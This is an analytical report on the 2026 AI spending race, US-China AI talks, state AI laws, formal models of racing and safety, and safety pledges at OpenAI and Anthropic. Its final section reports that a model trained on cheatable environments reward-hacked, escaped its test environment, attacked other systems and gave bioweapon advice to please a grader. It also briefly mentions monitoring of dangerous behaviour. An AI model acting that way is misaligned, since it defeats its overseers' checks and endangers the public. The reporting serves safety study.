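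At the start of December 2026 the message was again that Europe was falling behind. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) covers his speech in Paris on 3 December, in which he asked for more public and private money. He also wanted a substantial competitiveness fund in the next EU budget, according to UA.News' *Macron urges Europe to invest in AI*. The EU's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had just warned that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap. Realtid's *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare* adds that eight large companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, had agreed with European leaders to speed up AI development. The French presidency expects their projects to add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035. (This is a forecast of output, and a different €150 billion from the one that investors pledged in 2025.)

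Macron uses race language mainly to ask for money, but he also asks for rules. In an interview with Politico, he proposed independent tests of powerful models before their release and common safety standards that Europe would discuss with the United States and China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He also wants auditors to certify models made for children. His focus on money fits the research of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites. She finds that Europe lags in technology mostly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less because of its digital laws. Europe's public money is also limited. The EU's plan for at least seven gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, of which European and national public funding would cover up to €10 billion, according to the Egyptian news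 site El Balad. Officials hope that private investors will provide the rest.

### How much China spends

The argument that America can't risk slowing down depends on a rival being close, but China is far behind if the race is measured by spending.

| Measure | United States | China | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | State funds, and what large companies spend on their own data centres |
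| Capital spending, 2025 | $360–410 billion (five companies) | $84–98 billion (Bank of America forecast) | The American figure has no government money and includes warehouses; the Chinese one is a forecast with government money |
| AI computing infrastructure, early 2025 | about 10 | 1 | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Advanced models, to November 2026 | 59 | 35 | How good each model is |

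The private investment comparison, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1, is the most often quoted and the least useful. It comes from Stanford University's AI Index and mostly tracks money that goes into young companies. It leaves out Alibaba's $52 billion because that is a listed company's spending on its own business. It also leaves out state money, such as the $11 billion fund from a state-owned bank and the $8 billion national AI fund that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues mention. Because the Chinese state directs so much investment, these omissions make China look much weaker than it is.

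Bank of America's forecast from mid-2025 is closer to a like-for-like comparison. It puts Chinese spending, more than half of it by the government, at between a fifth and a little over a quarter of what the five American companies spent. The gap has probably widened since. At their latest quarterly rate, those five companies would spend as much in about three weeks as Alibaba plans to spend in three years.

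Chinese totals are still incomplete. Local governments do not report their spending uniformly, and cheap loans or electricity from the state are not counted as AI investment. When a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country, the rent is an operating cost, and the computers count as the owner's capital expenditure. Such rentals are common enough that the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. Although a dollar in China can't buy chips that the United States refuses to sell, it may buy more data centre because building costs differ.

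These omissions would have to be enormous to close a gap of several hundred billion dollars. China is much closer to America in the number of models than in money. Snabe's report lists 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Supporters of the boom can conclude that America needs every dollar to stay ahead, while critics can conclude that the money is not buying much of a lead. The totals alone cannot show who is right, because nobody knows how American models would compare if the companies had spent half as much.

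### The case for racing

The best case for racing is compatible with taking safety seriously. If AI will transform cyber operations, intelligence and weapons, a country is safer if it develops the technology before a hostile state does. The leading country can also offer others access to its technology, set the standards they follow and make a rival more willing to accept limits. A laboratory may also feel freer to stop and test a dangerous model when its lead is a year rather than a week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

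Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether dropping safety rules would achieve it. He finds that dropping them is worthwhile only if a lead in AI lasts, the rules slow development enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

A lead in AI can shrink quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 to 1.6 percentage points during 2024. Know-how spreads quickly through open models, theft and researchers who change jobs. Copying what a rival can do also becomes cheaper over time. Training a model at the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later.

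These figures are less conclusive than they look. Gaps in test scores must shrink as both sides approach full marks. Cheaper training also helps the leader, who can use the savings to build a better system. The measurements stop in February 2025, before any Stargate site was operating, so they can't show whether spending since then has lengthened the lead. Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Abiri grants that a year of superiority might be worth the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

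China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before public release, and Abiri uses them to show that the most common claim about China and how rules affect the AI race is wrong. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to delay its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But this example also weakens his argument, because six months is a long delay in an industry where he measures leads in months. China's regulators evidently felt this tension between regulation and speed, since their final rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

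Most of Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI. Financial start-ups that tested products under a British regulator's supervision got their authorisation 40 per cent faster, but the regulator had chosen the participants. American drug reviews became much quicker after 1992, when companies began paying fees that funded the reviewers. This shows the value of a well-staffed regulator, not that reviews cost nothing. A survey he presents as early evidence on AI rules is about investors in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. The evidence therefore shows that good rules can be cheap, but not that a given AI rule will be.

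The two premises have to be weighed together, because the importance of a delay depends on the size of the lead. In an invented example, a country leads its rival by six months and requires a safety test that delays each new model by two weeks, while the rival does no tests. If developers can train the next model during the test, the delay never accumulates, and the lead shrinks once, to five and a half months. If every test also holds up the next round of training, and there are four rounds a year, the country loses eight weeks a year, and its lead is gone in a little over three years. A reporting duty would cause even less delay than such a test, while a licence that takes six months could end the lead at once. Legislators therefore need to assess each rule separately, because the delay varies so much from one rule to another.

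How long leads last and how much rules delay a release are empirical questions that researchers could answer better than they have so far. Whether a lead makes a country safer is harder to answer, because the evidence would have to come from events that haven't happened, and because the answer also depends on how people weigh a Chinese lead against an accident that harms everyone. An essay in TIME compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. If the comparison is right, being ahead gives little protection, since someone who sprints may reach the riches first or may break the ice under everybody.

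### Laws passed during the boom

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI during the investment boom, although Abiri considers the security argument against meaningful regulation "nearly irresistible". California's governor signed its law in September 2025, two months after *Winning the Race* appeared. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, within days of Trump's order against state laws. Both laws impose these duties only above a compute threshold.

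California is an important test because so many AI companies are based there and could threaten to leave. The five large companies more than doubled their quarterly capital expenditure in the year after the governor signed the state's law, though they might have spent as much or more without it. Much of that money goes to other states, and a developer that sells to Californians can't avoid the law by building its data centre in Texas.

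The race argument did not prevent the laws, but it may have weakened them. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York's governor negotiated changes that brought her state's law closer to California's. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Companies had lobbied against stricter versions by raising concerns about start-ups, open models and conflicting state rules as well as China, so nobody can say how much the fear of losing a race contributed.

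### What has come of the dialogue with China

Opponents of binding limits on AI often argue that China would never agree to any. The US and Chinese governments have begun to test that claim, but they have agreed to nothing binding so far. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, China's commerce ministry said that officials had held the first dialogue during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports.

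During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides formally agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence".

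The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as topics for the US-China AI dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A lead in AI does not remove these dangers, since a terrorist group could use a stolen Chinese model as easily as an American one.

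The results so far are limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week after Bessent's speech, nobody had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

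But in his fuller wording, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and he did not say how either side would check on the other. Xi reportedly spoke more generally, calling for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced any results from a separate November round of the dialogue.

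The competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The two governments can evidently talk about accidents while each tries to hold the other back, but neither has offered to limit what it builds. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

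## What formal models say about spending races and safety

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an actual race, as opposed to talk of one, gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety. The strength of that reason depends on what a developer gains by doing so, and several researchers have built mathematical models to work it out. These models describe a few imaginary developers, what they want and what they can do. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would want to change its own choice, given what the others have chosen.

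### The gap between leader and follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

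A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s and the capability gap is Δ, the follower can overtake it only with safety just below s − Δ, which gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's payoff is s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when

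s = Δ ÷ e

If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would overtake it. The leader therefore chooses this level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With e at 0.5, a gap of 0.4 gives the leader a safety level of 0.8. The follower's payoff is then 0.4 whether it wins with a safety level of 0.4 or loses (0.8 × 0.5). If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

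Armstrong and colleagues assign capability by chance, so teams cannot buy it. If they could, the effect on safety would depend on which team spent the money. A follower that spent enough to cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 would cause the fall in safety just described, while a leader that widened the gap to 0.5 could take every precaution without losing its lead. If both bought the same amount of extra capability, safety would not change, however much they spent. The combined capex of five companies therefore would not show the effect on safety. A third team far behind the other two would not affect safety either, so France's money for Mistral would matter in this model only if Mistral became the leader or the runner-up.

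This formalizes the political argument that a leader has room to be careful. *Should there be just one western AGI project* applies similar reasoning to countries (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most mental work). The larger America's lead over China, the less reason America has to race. But under the same formula, a narrow lead is very dangerous, and most of the measured gaps between American and Chinese models were shrinking when Abiri collected them.

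### More teams, and teams that know more

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The table uses their formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
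| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because each must then treat itself as average. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). A team has more reason to cut safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

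Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everybody's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

Money comes in directly with Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer in their model buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

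performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The last exponent, θ, measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance. "Safety" means the odds against causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 is odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, the losers get nothing, and a disaster lowers every developer's payoff by d. Every developer pays for the compute it buys. In one version any developer can cause a disaster, and in the other only the winner can.

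When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer with four-to-one odds of avoiding disaster doubles its compute for both performance and safety, its odds are multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. With θ at 1.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 to one, a 77 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, because the added performance makes the system harder to secure and the extra safety work doesn't fully offset this. With θ at 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to one, or 83 per cent. Cheaper compute leads developers to buy more of it, so it reduces safety when θ is above α/β and increases safety when θ is below it.

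Epoch AI's projections for Google's Omaha site suggest that compute is getting cheaper. In this model, whether that helps or harms safety depends on θ, α and β, which nobody has measured for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues mention an encouraging 2022 finding by Anthropic researchers that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger. But harmless answers in a chat are only a small part of what would prevent a disaster.

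### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

Jensen and colleagues then model what happens when a government, or anyone else who controls the supply of compute, charges developers different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer always makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. This works less well if developers also value performance for its own sake. A small subsidy can make the race less safe, because the rivals are still competing.

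For many parameter values, a compute subsidy gives a safer result if it goes to the less careful developer than if it goes to the more careful one. Suppose one developer expects a disaster to be twice as bad for it as its rival expects, and so takes more care. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts precautions to keep up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for that, particularly when either of them could cause a disaster. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it has less reason to cut precautions, and the careful developer will not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

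Jensen and colleagues also define care as believing that safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is almost free, it is better for safety to help its more careful rival. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, helping the more careful one often reduces safety.

Vendor financing resembles such a subsidy when it gives one developer compute on better terms than others can get. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI leaves OpenAI's rivals able to compete, so it falls in the range where the model has no general result. The results are also less certain than theorems, because Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations by hand. They instead had a computer find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held in all of them.

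### How fast three laboratories would go

The models discussed so far leave out time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

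Delay gives safety research time to produce results before the most dangerous stage. Gan measures its value by how much one more month reduces the hazard, which is the accumulated risk of catastrophe. A laboratory slows down only if this reduction is large enough to compensate it for arriving later. Under a common rule the required reduction is 0.25 per cent a month, which is simply the cost of waiting for the money. For three racing laboratories it is about 8.3 per cent, made up as follows:

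- 0.25 per cent for waiting, as before.
- 0.5 per cent because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. The others bear the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality.
- 7.5 per cent for the contest, because a laboratory that arrives earlier than its rivals has a better chance of the commercial prize. A head start of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

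Under a common rule the contest disappears, since some laboratory wins the prize whatever the pace.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
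| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91 per cent of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. But the contest and the hazard externality amplify each other, so if the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent and the externality becomes the larger cause.

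The top row of the table is an input. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 per cent, then chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would arrive at it, so the contest's large share of the 8.3 per cent mostly reflects that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. The common rule is so slow partly because, in the model, each year of waiting loses only 3 per cent and no foreign rival catches up. The comparison between cases is more informative than any single figure.

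In one such comparison, a single laboratory adopts the common rule's pace. Its two rivals then reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent, only 27 per cent of the reduction achieved by the rule when it binds all three. Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Even if the audits led every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the laboratories would race faster and the risk would still be 54 per cent.

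In this model, compute doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do. The danger comes from how they use it, and a company could own any number of data centres without speeding up the race if it used them to serve customers. A rule on the share of compute used for research would need data on how companies split their compute between research and customers, which none of the five big companies publishes.

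### When two firms hold back

Two firms can also restrain each other without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at its own speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together, exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

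A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b. In the simplest case, the hazard does not depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety.

| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Only pacing |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a − b, because their gains at each other's expense cancel out. A hazard smaller than this extra growth is not worth avoiding. If the hazard is between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses its position while its rival keeps racing, so a race can also last. Above the upper cutoff, a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

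The rates in this example are abstract, not percentages per year. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.3 means a race. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard rules out a permanent race. Spending on safety research could therefore end a race without an agreement. But if the hazard grows with the leader's distance from safety, a race remains possible at low levels of risk, no matter how fast safety research advances.

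Firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about everybody else's losses, they would be more willing to slow down. They also pay nothing to develop AI. If racing cost hundreds of billions of dollars, saving money would be another reason to pause, though firms would still owe rent on leases they had already signed.

### More money for fewer firms

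In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) come closest to asking whether a spending boom is dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms are competing. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer, because each firm has room for safety work as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Restricting compute could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.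 One remedy the researchers consider is to limit the number of firms and then support those that remain.

Above the critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an invented example, a rival will build AGI whatever a firm does, with a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to the firm. Staying out is then worth −3. If the firm joins, it has an even chance of a prize worth 2, provided there is no catastrophe. That adds 0.7, so joining is worth −2.3. The firm therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI. It would still join if its entry raised the risk to 36 per cent.

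*The Suicide Region*, by Tan, describes a similar puzzle between countries. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty implies that the United States and China should wait before committing money to a technology this unpredictable, yet both are investing faster. Tan explains this as a race to act before the other does. RAND, an American research organisation, used a mathematical model to weigh the advantage of moving first against the risks, and its results also suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

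The models don't entirely agree on the effect of the number of competitors. Gan finds that adding laboratories raises total risk in every case calculated, but individual laboratories may race less hard if each new one brings its own hazard. Applying these results also requires deciding which firms to count. The five companies with the largest capital spending are not the same as the developers of the most advanced models, and Oracle mostly builds for one of those developers.

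### If safety sells, or rivals can see each other

All these models except some versions of Jensen's assume that safety conflicts with speed, but for some products it doesn't. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which few people would buy if it performed well but was unsafe. In their model, such products have a θ of zero or less, and cheaper compute then makes developers safer, which reverses the earlier result about prices. The advice about subsidies can also reverse. When either developer could cause a disaster and θ is high, a moderate subsidy does less harm if it goes to the more productive developer. When θ is low, it should go to the less productive one, because closely matched developers both stay safe. If safety and speed didn't conflict in Armstrong's model, precautions would raise a team's score instead of lowering it, and every team would choose complete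 safety.

*Should there be just one western AGI project* calls competition to offer safer systems a race to the top. It works only if customers want safer systems and can tell which ones they are. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or an agent deletes their files. They are much less able to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon or would evade its developer's control, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Developers can therefore probably win customers by preventing everyday faults, but much less by preventing the catastrophes that the formal models are about.

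The effect of firms' knowledge about each other is less clear, because the formal models give opposite results. Knowledge increases the danger in Armstrong's model, while secrecy increases it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If a firm can hide its latest AI model until release, it can race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased AI models.

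The answers differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot react, so a team that learns more can only discover that it needs to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously, and a firm that expects its rival to notice and retaliate has less to gain by cheating. This seems more realistic for AI developers, who release models every few months and can change course between them, although a single decisive breakthrough would be closer to Armstrong's model. Gan's model supports openness more strongly. In it, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real laboratories, however, publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

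Telling rivals sooner that a firm has stopped racing can backfire when firms distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they learn slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, learning faster can at first make things worse, because each firm waits for the other to stop first, but it helps again once firms learn fast enough.

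### Whether a pledge works as a signal

An investment announcement might be a signal to rivals. None of these models includes announcements, but they imply what a believed one would do. In the earlier example of two teams with e = 0.5, if the follower is really 0.4 behind but announces a data centre so large that the leader thinks the gap will be 0.1, the leader cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2 and still wins. The follower's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1, because it now faces an 80 per cent chance of disaster in a race it was always going to lose. A follower would therefore have no reason to bluff, but a leader would if it could persuade the follower to give up, which would make the race safer.

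In *Racing to Ruin*, the harm comes from lost trust. If a $500 billion pledge convinces a rival that a company will never stop, the rival has less reason to stop, even if nobody spends the money. A pledge alone could therefore reverse the result that watchful, trusting firms hold back.

Rivals have good reason to doubt a spending pledge. Making one costs almost nothing, so a company with no intention of building could announce the same figure. A lease as strict as Oracle's in New Mexico is more convincing, because competitors can be fairly sure that Oracle will pay for the buildings, though they cannot tell whether OpenAI will use them to train models or to serve customers. If Stargate's partners meant their pledge to scare others out of the race, it did not work on the big companies, which kept raising their capital spending. The pledge makes more sense as a message to politicians and investors,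 who had something to offer in return.

Promises of restraint have the same problem. According to the University of Chicago article, a firm can benefit from promising to go slower and invest more in safety because its rivals should then slow down too, but only if they believe the promise. Heavy debts and long leases make the promise less believable, since the firm needs revenue to pay for them. The promise would be more believable if the firm could earn that revenue by selling its computing capacity to customers and let outsiders check that it was doing so.

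### What the models leave to be measured

For a spending race to be harmful in these models, the money has to bring followers closer to the leader, improve performance faster than safety, or go to an industry with too many competitors. None of the papers provides evidence that these conditions hold in 2026 or uses data on what companies have spent. It would help to know the gap between the leading developers, the share of compute that each uses for research, and how much extra safety work a more capable model needs. Developers have some of these figures and could publish them. Gan's results depend most on the probability of catastrophe, which is for now a matter of expert judgement.

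## Safety pledges and training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In most race models, a developer under pressure from rivals uses less of its compute for safety than it would like. In July 2023, OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It pledged to give this work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

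The team never came close to getting that much, according to a May 2024 Fortune report citing people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left OpenAI, and the company had disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is less than 1 per cent of its total three years later. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke a promise that would soon have required only a small share of its compute. It did so eight months before the Stargate announcement, when it had far fewer chips, so the episode may be better evidence about scarcity than about a spending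 boom. New data centres ease that scarcity, but managers still have to give some of the new chips to safety researchers.

Outsiders can't check whether laboratories keep their pledges of compute for safety research. No laboratory appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to such research, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. The nearest current figure is for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its most capable models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the models rather than train them. If a model needs 1,000 chips to attempt a set of tasks, the monitoring systems need about 200 more. This figure is separate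 from the 20 per cent promised in 2023, which was for research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which matched levels of AI capability with the precautions each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. The promise was still in place in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient safeguards.

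Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

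Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

The new policy still promises delays in some cases, depending on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It does not promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The race models predict the most corner-cutting in that situation, which is also where a promise to delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

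The promises also cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, even when the policy did not require it. The contents page of the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists the appendix on competitors.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the commitment to pause was never as binding as it sounded. But that commitment did not include any such condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credited it for saying so openly and for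 not doing so right before a release.

The rewrite is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety promise, because Anthropic gives competition as its reason. It is weaker evidence that spending does so, since Anthropic cites the behaviour of other developers and does not mention its own leases, debts or need for revenue. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". The consequences could reach beyond one company, since GovAI counts 11 others that have adopted similar frameworks and notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. A law that requires developers to publish a safety plan is less effective if they can write a weaker plan.

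### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

Anthropic dropped the promise but stopped part of its work within two months anyway. Both companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The tasks and the software around them are called environments. In a badly designed environment, a model can earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

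Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it froze, for about a month, all changes to the environments it used in production. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

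To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making biological weapons when doing so would satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The work that improved capability grew faster than the checks on it, although nobody decided to be unsafe. Cutting corners might happen this way inside a company. Anthropic does not say why it was producing environments so quickly. Competition is an obvious possible explanation, but the same post shows that the company could stop and repair the process when it chose to.

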